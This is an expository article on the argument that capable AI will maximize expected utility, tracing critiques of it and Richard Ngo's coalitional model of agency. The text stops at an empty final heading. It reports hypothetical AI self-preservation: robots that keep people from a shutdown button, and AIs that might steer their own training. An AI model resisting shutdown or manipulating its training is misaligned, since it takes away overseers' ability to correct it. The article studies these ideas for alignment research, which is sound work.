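# Richard Ngo's coalitional model of agency and the claim that capable AI will maximize expected utility

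## The claim that capable AI will maximize expected utility, and the first objections (2007–2021)

Coalitional agency is a model of minds, human or artificial, in which an agent is a group of smaller agents that compete, bargain and keep agreements with one another. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, proposed it as an alternative to the standard picture of a rational agent, the expected-utility maximizer. A maximizer has a single utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score, and it chooses the action with the highest average score, weighting each outcome by its probability. Since the late 2000s, some people who study the risks of advanced AI have argued that any sufficiently capable system will behave like a maximizer, however its designers built it. Ngo doubted that argument for years before offering his own model.

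The argument matters because a capable maximizer would probably be dangerous. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Steve Omohundro (2007) used a chess program as his example. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter, energy and space, so a program whose goal is to win chess games has a reason to acquire them. It also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't win games once it is off. Nobody has to program in either tendency. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and added that an explicit goal to the contrary can override a drive, though the agent then achieves less of its other aims.

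By the same reasoning, a maximizer is hard to correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a well-known example in a 2016 Stanford lecture, published in abridged form as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. A robot scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Its designers add a suspend button and a rule that once someone has pressed it, the robot scores 1 for shutting down safely and 0 otherwise. If the robot expects a better score with the button unpressed, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it expects a better score with the button pressed, it has a reason to press the button itself. Adding a term that makes the two best expected scores equal also fails, because the term cancels whatever the robot would lose by disabling the button. The robot then acts as though nobody will ever press it.

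### Expected utility and the four axioms

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, explains expected utility with fruit. Suppose Alice values an orange as much as 2 apples, and a plum as much as half an apple. A stranger offers her a coin flip in exchange for 1 apple, with 1 orange on heads and 3 plums on tails. Measured in apples, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. Keeping the apple is worth 1, so a maximizer trades. The unit is arbitrary, since doubling every utility would not change Alice's choices. Yudkowsky therefore warns against thinking of utility as a separate thing that people ought to pursue instead of fruit.

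In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which agents fit this description. They considered preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and proved that an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, now known as the VNM axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
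- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B still does so when both options come with the same chance of getting some third thing, C, instead.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

### The coherence argument

Economists who followed von Neumann and Morgenstern treated the axioms as conditions a rational person would accept. Omohundro thought this was a weak basis for predictions about an AI that had emerged from some complicated process. He looked for a stronger basis in the harm an agent would suffer by violating the axioms. He searched for what he called vulnerabilities, situations in which an agent uses up resources without gaining anything that it values.

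Circular preferences are the simplest case. An agent might prefer San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley, and be willing to pay $50 to move to a city it likes better. Starting in San Francisco, it pays $50 to move to San Jose, another $50 to move to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. It is now $150 poorer in the same city, and willing to repeat the cycle. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it worse off by its own preferences. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, because staying put would have left it in the same city with more money. Any consistent ranking of the cities would have avoided this loss, whichever city it put first.

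Violations of independence are harder to spot. Yudkowsky illustrates one with a version of the Allais paradox, an experiment on human choice. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. But the second pair of options is the first pair offered only if a coin lands heads, so no utility function fits both preferences. If the utility of $1 million is more than nine-tenths the utility of $5 million (counting the utility of $0 as zero), then halving both sides cannot reverse the order.

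Yudkowsky turns this into a loss by adding a switch with two settings. If a coin comes up tails, A gives the player $1 million and B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. Heads pays nothing on either setting. The switch starts at A, and before the flip a player with the usual preferences pays a penny to move it to B. If the coin then comes up tails, the player prefers the certain $1 million to the 90% chance of $5 million, and pays another penny to move the switch back. The player ends up with $1 million minus two pennies, and would have had the full $1 million by leaving the switch alone.

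Inconsistent beliefs can lead to similar losses. Someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails will swap an apple for a bet that gives them 0.8 of an apple on heads and 0.8 on tails, because they value the bet at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They are certain to lose 0.2 of an apple, since they get 0.8 whichever way the coin lands.

Put together, the coherence argument runs roughly as follows.

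1. An agent that no one can describe as maximizing expected utility will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy.
2. Dominated strategies waste things the agent wants, so the agent, its designers or the process that trains it has a reason to get rid of them.
3. Stronger and more general optimization gets rid of more of them.
4. A sufficiently capable AI will therefore look like an expected-utility maximizer.
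5. Expected-utility maximizers tend to seek resources and resist correction.

Omohundro based his argument on self-improvement. He described a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. Evolution removes irrationality only in situations that occur, and the bird's ancestors had never encountered shiny bumpers. He argued that a self-improving machine would look ahead for situations in which it might behave like the bird, and fix itself beforehand. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the paper behind the talk, concluded that self-improving systems converge on the kind of agent von Neumann described.

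Yudkowsky's version is more guarded, because it concerns only how the AI looks to humans. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) quotes a summary in which he predicted that strong, general optimization would eliminate coherence violations "so easily computed as to be humanly predictable". Perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent. But if a superintelligence still goes in circles because the circle is too hard to detect, humans will not detect it either, so the machine will look coherent to them. Yudkowsky also listed ways such optimization might not happen. For instance, someone might apply large amounts of computing power to a fixed set of known algorithms and stop the result from modifying itself. He gave a 75% probability that an AI powerful enough to matter would have undergone strong, general optimization.

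He also described his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and pointed to harder results for the actual theorems. He noted that the conclusion does not specify how the agent works internally. A hospital administrator who saves as many lives as possible on a fixed budget will act as if a life had a consistent price, but may never have thought of a number. If the administrator accepts every option below $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000 and never meets one in between, any price in that gap fits the choices. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the theorems people cite do not establish step 1.

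### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, pressed on exactly this "as if" in 2018. He pointed out that it is possible to describe any behaviour whatever as maximizing expected utility. Write down the agent's policy, which specifies the action it takes after every possible history of the world. Then define a utility function over histories and actions:

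U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, and any other policy scores 0 wherever it departs from the agent's, so the agent maximizes U. (If the run can end early, an agent might give up a point now to keep running and collect more later, so U must stay at 0 after the first departure.) Shah acknowledged that he was not the first to notice this.

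By the construction above, a robot that only twitches, perhaps because its motors run off a random number generator, perfectly maximizes expected utility. Nobody can money-pump it, since it has no preferences to trade on. Yet it gathers no resources and does not try to avoid being switched off. If it breaks down, its utility function rated breaking down at that moment highest. The same goes for an agent that always picks the option labeled "A". Shah added that such agents could even be intelligent, in the sense of containing an excellent model of how the world would respond to each action, as long as the model did not influence what they did.

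So step 4 of the argument is true but has almost no content, and step 5 does not follow from it. An AI is worrying if it is goal-directed, meaning that it acts to bring about particular outcomes, and the theorems do not show that it will be. Shah deliberately left the notion of goal-directedness intuitive. He later illustrated how odd the inference is with a deterministic universe that the AI can predict perfectly. Probabilities play no role there, so most of the VNM axioms are irrelevant and roughly only transitivity remains. If AI is dangerous in our universe, it should be dangerous in that one too, but hardly anyone would try to derive a catastrophe from the fact that a machine that picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C.

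On this view, the VNM theorem compresses an agent's choices among infinitely many lotteries over N outcomes into N numbers, without restricting what those numbers are.

Shah accepted that AI may have goals and may be dangerous. He agreed that no one would build the twitching robot. People may well build goal-directed systems because such systems are useful, and he expected an AI with an explicitly written utility function to be goal-directed most of the time. But these are claims about people, economics and training methods, and they need arguments about those things. In a late 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Shah declared "violent agreement" with the idea that planning by consequences is a major source of danger and that people will end up building systems that do it.

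Some critics replied that the all-purpose utility function is a cheat. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, granted that being a maximizer of some function implies nothing, since every object in the universe is one. He argued that when it is a good idea to model a system as a maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed. This is plausible, and it fits the twitching robot, whose utility function only restates its policy and so doesn't improve anyone's predictions. But his argument gives up the original inference, because we now have to find out for each system whether the model is useful.

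John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a related complaint. He argued that coherence theorems yield testable predictions when applied to a system that plainly needs some resource, such as a bacterium searching for food. Shah agreed, and said he was objecting to the abstract inference from "intelligent" to "dangerous" without any facts about the system.

### States and histories

Ngo agreed with Shah but thought the problem was more fundamental. In the VNM theorem, coherence is a property of an agent's preferences at one moment, over lotteries it may never face, but the argument about AI concerns a system's observed behaviour over time. Applying coherence to behaviour requires deciding what counts as an outcome. Ngo examined two candidates, world-states (snapshots of the universe at an instant) and world-trajectories (ways the universe could play out from beginning to end).

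If preferences are over trajectories, no behaviour is incoherent. The traveller who spends $150 to return to San Francisco may like histories that contain round trips. Yudkowsky uses that traveller as his example of incoherence, so he presumably means preferences over states.

But preferences over states alone exclude some goals that seem sensible, and no theorem shows that an agent must care only about states. Ngo's example is an author who wants to write a book so timeless that at least one person reads it every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment doesn't contain enough information to show whether the author has succeeded, because the records for some years may be lost or forged. Shah's example is a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and wouldn't be content to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. People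 who care about keeping promises or acting honestly, and not just about results, also have preferences over histories.

Even if preferences are defined over states, the traveller's choices need not be inconsistent. The traveller is older at the end of the loop and remembers the trip, so being in San Francisco then is a different state from being there at the start. Strictly, no agent ever faces the same choice twice, so no sequence of choices can expose a contradiction. People ignore such differences when they judge one another. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later looks inconsistent, but the second offer comes with the memory of the refusal, and no theorem rules out an agent that cares enormously about that memory.

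Ngo soon lost confidence in the details of his two definitions and rewrote much of the post, while keeping its conclusion. The new version described more ways in which any behaviour can count as coherent. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes can do anything without inconsistency, and an observer who cannot see an agent's beliefs can always explain its behaviour by attributing strange beliefs to it. Requiring "reasonable" beliefs, or sorting outcomes by the features humans find important, would rule out these cases, but the result would then depend on those human judgments rather than on the mathematics. Ngo preferred to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and to speak instead of goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective.

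Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to debates on AI alignment, tried to defend the argument. Dai proposed grouping together all trajectories that no optimization process in our part of the universe would distinguish, and treating each group as one outcome. Nobody cares whether a robot twitches in one random sequence or another, so both sequences fall in the same group, and no utility function over groups can single out the robot's actual twitches. Shah's construction then fails. Ngo replied that the argument now depends on empirical facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence adds little once those facts are known. His reply seems logically right, but it concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky, whose claim had always been about what optimization produces. Yudkowsky was still criticizing Shah's objection on this ground in 2026.

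### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepted that any behaviour could be coherent but denied that this settles much. Shah had reasoned about logical implication, but forecasting AI depends on probability, and coherence can make some behaviours likelier than others without ruling any out.

For that to work, coherence has to depend on more than outward behavior, and Grace argued that it does. In her example, a shopping assistant agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 version that adds morning classes, then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer can invent a utility function that rates this sequence best. But if the assistant just wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently from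 one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice this and change, it has a reason to. Grace compared this to two couples in parked cars, one enjoying the stillness and the other deadlocked over whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from the street, but only the deadlocked couple is likely to drive off.

Grace saw three ways that pressure towards coherence could act: agents may reform themselves, designers or training may select for coherence, and coherent agents may outcompete the rest. Reform would probably leave an agent close to where it started. An agent that wavers between trading ten and fifteen blue balls for a red ball will more likely settle on twelve than come to value one exact sequence of trades. And since it no longer works against itself, it will push harder towards what it wants. Grace therefore guessed that pressure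 towards coherence is usually pressure towards goal-directedness, and at least weakly towards risk.

She did not claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans still fail the Allais test after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. A system with nothing like preferences might be under no such pressure at all. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary from AI Impacts, the research group where Grace worked, also describes this limit.

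In the comments, Shah and Grace found that they mostly agreed. Both thought coherence may turn an agent that weakly has goals into one that strongly has them. Shah doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all, and thought it at best questionable whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything. Grace suggested replacing "imply" with "entail" in the title of Shah's post, since people often use "imply" to mean "make likely", and the title now uses "entail".

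Ngo was less satisfied. He commented that the main thing missing was an account of what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer, rather than a better probabilistic argument. Grace had appealed to internal preferences, but in a footnote she described them as tendencies to favour certain outcomes, which is behaviour again. Ngo wrote "I just don't know what it means" about the claim that anything with weak goals has reason to become a maximizer; he did not say the claim was false.

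Ngo compared utility to health points, the number in a video game that measures how close a character is to death. One can prove theorems about health points within a game, and they clearly have something to do with health. Another commenter replied that it would be a great advance if someone proved that doctors should sort emergency patients by such a number. Ngo accepted that use in triage, but he would not want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points, because the concept has no meaning at the level of cells and tissues. He thought people who reason about the design of advanced AI in terms of utilities make the same mistake. He suggested that understanding goals means talking about concepts, instincts and desires, and what each does within a mind as a whole.

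Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the point later in 2021, in remarks that open the log of the Shah and Yudkowsky discussion. Yudkowsky held that abstractions like probability theory should be judged by different standards from an empirical theory such as Newton's gravity, which earned trust by predicting Neptune. For abstractions, he thought the question was how anyone knows that real systems come close to them. Ngo said he had a prior question: "Does the abstraction even make sense?" Until Yudkowsky could spell it out in full, Ngo wanted advance predictions from it, to tell whether it was a crisp concept or an evocative metaphor.

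## Incomplete preferences and committees of subagents (2019–2023)

Shah and Ngo argued that we can predict little about how an AI will behave from the fact that it can be described as a maximizer. Other critics challenged the first step of the coherence argument, which holds that any agent that can't be described as a maximizer will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. They mainly questioned completeness, the first of the four VNM axioms. An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good.

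### A committee that orders pizza

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes an agent that prefers any pizza topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. It won't trade pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni.

No ordinary utility function produces these choices. If pepperoni had the higher utility, the agent would give up mushroom to get it. If the two had equal utility, the agent would be willing to swap them back and forth for free. But nobody can money-pump this agent. Every trade it accepts gets it a pizza it likes better, and its preferences contain no loops, so it never pays to return to where it started.

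We can write a utility function that respects the preferences the agent does have by listing the pizzas so that each comes after every pizza the agent likes less, then using its position as its utility. But pepperoni can come before or after mushroom in such a list, and choosing an order treats the missing preference as a fact we haven't discovered yet. Wentworth thought that some real systems have no such preference to discover, because they prefer to stay where they are.

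He suggested thinking of the agent as a committee of two subagents, each with an ordinary utility function. One cares only about having pepperoni, the other cares only about having mushrooms, and both must consent to any change. Each pizza has two scores, one for each subagent. Cheese scores (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1), and a pizza with both toppings (1, 1). The first subagent vetoes trading a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one because the trade lowers its score, and the second vetoes the reverse trade for the same reason.

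The same construction works for any loop-free preferences over a finite number of options. The number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences, the smallest number of scores for which one option is preferred to another exactly when it does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. The pizza agent needs two members. An agent that strictly ranks all its options needs only one, so an ordinary maximizer is a committee with a single member. If there are infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

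Wentworth's main real-world example was a financial market. Markets are about as hard to exploit as anything we know of, but a market does not in general have a utility function, because wealth moves between traders as they trade. Economists call this the nonexistence of a representative agent. Prices can return to last year's levels while different people hold the money, and the market as a whole then makes different choices. The traders never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between one distribution and another.

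An individual's preferences can depend on the past in the same way. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. *Why Subagents?* handles this by splitting New York into two states, one for each route. The traveller has no preference between these states because they can't move directly from one to the other, so the committee construction applies again. Wentworth thought human behaviour was probably like this. He bet that an AI able to read a person's preferences from a full brain scan would find several optimizers negotiating rather than just one, though he doubted that either picture was complete.

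All of this applies only to choices without uncertainty. Wentworth conjectured that under uncertainty the committee's members would become expected-utility maximizers, but he called the problem wide open. Nau (2006) had already answered part of it in the statistics literature. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* dropped completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and showed that a set of expected utilities, rather than a single one, then represents the agent's preferences. But Nau assumed the remaining axioms, while Wentworth wanted the harder result of deriving the committee from the fact that nobody can exploit the system.

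### Thornley's critique

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* examines what the theorems cited in the coherence argument prove. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem says that an agent whose preferences satisfy their axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, and it doesn't mention dominated strategies. Leonard Savage's theorem has the same form, except that Savage derived the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given.

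The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had cited as one of the real coherence theorems, does concern domination. It covers policies that specify an action for each possible observation. Under the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so nobody can use it to show that agents need complete preferences.

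Thornley traced the mistake to Omohundro, who left completeness out of his derivation and so confused transitivity with the absence of loops. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, violates transitivity even though its preferences contain no loop.

Thornley argued that an agent forced to choose between two options can fail to pick one reliably without being indifferent, so having to choose doesn't guarantee complete preferences. The agent may instead have what he called a preferential gap. Adding a dollar to one option distinguishes the two cases. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. If they considered the egg and the album equally good, they would prefer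 the egg plus a dollar to the album.

The philosopher Ruth Chang had suggested a money pump for agents with gaps, and Johan Gustafsson discussed it in a 2022 book on money-pump arguments. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A-minus the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A-minus and has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A-minus. It has no objection to either trade, so it might make both and end up with the same egg and a dollar less.

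But the agent's preferences don't force it to make either trade, and Thornley proposed a policy that stops it from making both. Under this policy, the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it therefore refuses A-minus and keeps the album. It loses nothing by refusing, because it never preferred A-minus to the album.

Thornley argued that the policy could never force an agent to act against its preferences, given that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces B and C. It prefers B to C, but the policy forbids B because B is worse than A. Since C is worse than B, both remaining options are worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A. If the agent can't look ahead, Thornley would blame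 any losses on its ignorance rather than its preferences.

One commenter found a case where the policy forbids a trade that would improve the agent's situation. An agent turns down X for a gamble that looks better, the gamble turns out badly, and someone then offers the agent a slightly worse version of X. Thornley accepted the objection and restricted the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since turning X down.

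If the policy works, it also undermines Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity, which all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. The philosopher Adam Bales also rejected the coherence argument, but he argued in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that it fails chiefly at continuity, because an agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk but never suffers a guaranteed loss. He suspected that the money pump for completeness succeeds for the purpose of predicting AI behaviour.

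Many of the objections in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems* were to its title. One commenter compared it to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because someone could reject the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem. The commenter argued that, in ordinary usage, a coherence theorem is any theorem showing that agents who follow certain principles have a certain property, and that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result obviously qualifies. Most of the writers Thornley quoted had not claimed that a theorem proves advanced AI will maximize expected utility. Grace, for example, had noted that the situations in which an agent loses out might never arise.

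This seems a fair complaint about the title, but it doesn't support the first step of the argument. Thornley was denying a weaker claim, that every agent that can't be described as an expected utility maximizer would follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. None of the theorems proves this, whatever we call them.

Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing piece by arguing that whenever an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump, and the agent has no reason to object. When Thornley pointed to the policy, Yudkowsky answered that nobody can dominate a rock either, since it has no preferences. He asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, is not dominated, and still can't be viewed as a maximizer. Thornley replied that we can describe a rock as indifferent between everything,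 which makes its preferences complete, and that an agent with a gap between the egg and the album could be arbitrarily powerful.

Yudkowsky wanted to see what such an agent would do. Another commenter described one that cares about apples and bananas, prefers one basket to another only if the first has at least as many of each fruit, and follows Thornley's policy. The commenter then asked how a maximizer would outcompete it. This is probably the right question, because the coherence argument was supposed to explain why agents that don't maximize lose out.

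### Wentworth and Lorell's contract

Nate Soares of MIRI, meanwhile, had persuaded Wentworth that the members of his committee would make deals with one another until the committee had complete preferences. Wentworth returned to the idea after reading a contest entry in which Thornley proposed using preferential gaps to build AI that accepts being shut down. Such an AI would have preferences between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between shutting down earlier and later, so it would have no reason to use resources to change when it shuts down. Thornley developed the proposal further in February 2024 and September 2025.

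Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagined two people, John and David, sharing a pizza. They get three chances to swap it for one with a random topping, and either can veto a swap. The first two columns of numbers below are the utilities from the original example. The last two are a worked illustration that assumes the pair start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings.

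| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Chance of ending with it, no contract | Chance with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. So before the offers begin, they could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on the first move and David gives up his on the second. Each move leaves one of them worse off, but together they turn mushroom into pepperoni.

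The simple version of this deal may be unfair. If chances to move from anchovy to pepperoni are much more common than chances to move from mushroom to anchovy, David gives up more than he gets. Wentworth and Lorell solved this by randomizing. When John and David sign, a random draw decides whether each loses his veto, and the probabilities are set to keep the overall chance of ending up with anchovy the same. Such probabilities always exist, because the chance of anchovy rises smoothly with the probability that John gives up his veto and falls smoothly with the probability that David gives up his.

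In the illustration, John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 7/9. The contract then moves 4.8 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else, so both are better off on average.

The contract depends on what Wentworth and Lorell called strong incompleteness, in which the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. The third option here is anchovy. In Thornley's example it is the wedding album, which the agent can't rank against the egg with or without the dollar. The agent in *Why Subagents?* doesn't have strongly incomplete preferences, since the only ranking it lacks is between pepperoni and mushroom. A utility function that gives those two the same value, combined with a slight reluctance to trade, describes that agent well enough.

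Wentworth and Lorell argued that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because the agent can always improve its prospects by filling in some of the missing rankings. Once no strong incompleteness remains, the options fall into ranked groups of equals, which gives a utility function. They concluded that a committee of maximizers has an incentive to become a single maximizer, a claim that later mattered for Ngo's coalitions. They also argued that if a market has no representative agent, somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts.

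They presented the argument as a sketch and listed problems with it. John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. If they disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probabilities that suit them both, though they could perhaps get around this with bets or insurance. Bargaining might also break down.

Thornley thought the argument depended entirely on the short-sightedness. John and David veto anything that looks worse to either of them right now, even when it leads to something better for both. Thornley suggested that they instead reject a sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in a result that is at least as good for every member and better for at least one, and choose freely among the rest. If the pair have mushroom and know they can trade it for anchovy and then trade that for pepperoni, this rule stops them from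 settling for mushroom. They get what the contract would have given them without needing the contract, and their preferences remain incomplete.

The contract argument therefore doesn't show that an agent would choose to complete its own preferences. An agent that sees the better sequence can take it without completing them, and one that doesn't see it won't know what it missed, so it has no reason to change. The argument does apply when something far-sighted, such as a designer or a training process, sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. But a designer who wants incomplete preferences, perhaps so that the AI will accept shutdown, can try to keep them.

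Wentworth replied that the problem arises because an agent can care about the future without knowing which trades it will get. Thornley extended the rule to such cases by treating an uncertain sequence of trades as a gamble, which led to a dispute about which gambles an agent must accept. Suppose someone can't rank a career in accounting against one in music, even if either salary changes by a dollar. They can become an accountant now, or flip a coin between becoming a musician and becoming an accountant who earns a dollar more. Either result of the flip would be better than the original accounting job or impossible to rank against it, so one commenter thought the person should flip the coin.

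Thornley answered that this principle leads to cyclic preferences. It ranks a music career above a coin flip between music with a dollar less and accounting with a dollar more, and it ranks that coin flip above an accounting career, so music beats accounting. The same reasoning with the two careers switched puts accounting above music. This is a strong reply, since money pumps exploit cyclic preferences.

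### Petersen's result

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proved theorems supporting this side of the argument. Petersen called an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. Under the paper's decision rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first finds the plans that are acceptable to it now, then picks any of them that was not strictly worse than another at an earlier point. An agent that follows this rule and plans by working backwards from its final choices is invulnerable, even under uncertainty, and the rule never requires it to choose against its preferences. The proof covers any finite tree of choices, however large, so it also answers Wentworth's complaint that Thornley's examples were too small to be realistic.

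An agent can therefore avoid dominated strategies without having complete preferences, but it might still come to act as if its preferences were complete. Charlie Steiner had raised this worry in reply to Thornley, pointing out that an agent whose choices always stay consistent with its past ones will look more and more like an ordinary maximizer. Thornley agreed that this could happen after enough varied choices, though it might take a very long time. After choosing A over B, such an agent must act as if it prefers A to a slightly worse version of B, but it can still choose either A or a slightly better version of B.

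Petersen called this process trammelling and tried to show that it has limits. Suppose the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. Then it will always have at least as many options it can choose between arbitrarily as there are groups, even if options it had never thought of keep turning up. These are roughly the best options in each group. For cases where the agent knows what choices lie ahead, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* relies on a conceptual argument instead. If a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, we can then predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay.

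Wentworth was not convinced that this helps with shutdown. As he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Even an AI with no initial preference about its shutdown button might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses it, and then stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen replied that the initial lack of preference is only one part of Thornley's proposal, and that other requirements are meant to stop the AI from interfering with the button.

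The two then moved towards a behavioural test of whether the AI turns down every chance to spend resources on getting the button pressed or keeping it unpressed. Petersen thought the limits on trammelling were a reason for optimism, but had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it followed both Dynamic Strong Maximality and the rest of Thornley's requirements.

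## Ngo's model of an agent as a coalition (2024–2025)

Wentworth used a committee of subagents to describe preferences that no single utility function fits. Ngo instead came to subagents by asking how an AI's goals would change as it became smarter. He had argued that an AI would keep unifying and simplifying its goals until it became a "squiggle-maximizer", an agent that fills the universe with some tiny pattern of no value to anyone else. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), he suggested that this might not happen because the AI's existing goals might resist being simplified in this way.

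The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that almost any agent has a reason to preserve its goals, because an agent whose goals have changed won't want to restore the old ones. But a learning agent changes the concepts in which it expresses its goals. Ngo's example is a medieval believer who wants above all to get their soul into heaven, and who later realizes that souls and heaven don't exist. The believer could drop the goal, or adopt a similar one such as avoiding torture while alive. Keeping the goal unchanged would mean reasoning forever about what to do if God existed after all. Ngo therefore expected agents to balance preserving their goals against simplifying them, and he modelled the balance as a negotiation.

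The model rests on three assumptions, and Ngo had doubts about all of them.

- An agent's goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and protect their own interests. In 2024 people still disputed whether whole AI systems had that kind of awareness, let alone parts of them. Ngo found it plausible for large subagents, such as a broad worldview, and less so for smaller ones.
- The agent also has a goal of making its goals more systematic, and this goal bargains with the others over how they develop. The obvious objection is that training changes a neural network whether or not it agrees. Ngo replied that AIs may eventually influence their own training by choosing the data, by controlling what they explore or think about during training, or by persuading people to train them differently.
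- Outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, though they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements. Here Ngo asked what would make an agreement binding at all. A later, smarter version of the agent may find an old promise very costly, and the earlier version was probably too limited to predict whether its successor would keep it. His tentative answer was that an agent that breaks its past self's promises gives its future self a reason to do the same.

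If the assumptions hold, an agent's final goals depend heavily on its starting point. A simple subagent that secured influence early can keep it after the others have outgrown that subagent, much as childhood ambitions still affect adults. The squiggle-maximizer becomes a limiting case in which the goal of being systematic has unlimited bargaining power. Ngo also suggested that human oversight could help even if an AI could evade it. A subagent that sided with humans could gain influence by threatening to report the others, even if it never reported anything.

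Ngo expected Yudkowsky to object that such bargains break down among agents much smarter than humans. He answered that greater intelligence makes more mutually beneficial bargains possible, and that honouring old commitments becomes less of a burden as an agent gains resources. He hoped AIs would treat humans in this way, but warned against wishful thinking.

In 2025 Ngo, by then an independent researcher, published a fuller version of the model. He began with two objections to expected utility theory. First, the theory separates beliefs from goals, but real agents build both from the same concepts, so new concepts change both at once. Second, agents learn many habits by trial and error before they have any idea why the habits work, and such habits are hard to describe as choices based on beliefs and goals. Ngo later argued that agents need subagents to cope with domains where they must invent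 new concepts, a claim that Cole Wyeth disputed.

Ngo was drawn to active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats the brain as a hierarchy of predictions. When a prediction conflicts with sensory input, the brain can either revise the prediction or act to make it come true. In this theory, a goal is a prediction so rigid that acting is easier than revising. Ngo thought the theory lacked an account of how goals compete within one agent. He wanted a "scale-free" theory, one that applies equally to parts of a mind, people, companies and countries. One commenter doubted that these scales are so alike, arguing that evolution strongly favors cooperation among the parts of an animal because they live or die together, a bond that separate animals lack.

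### Sharing a cake

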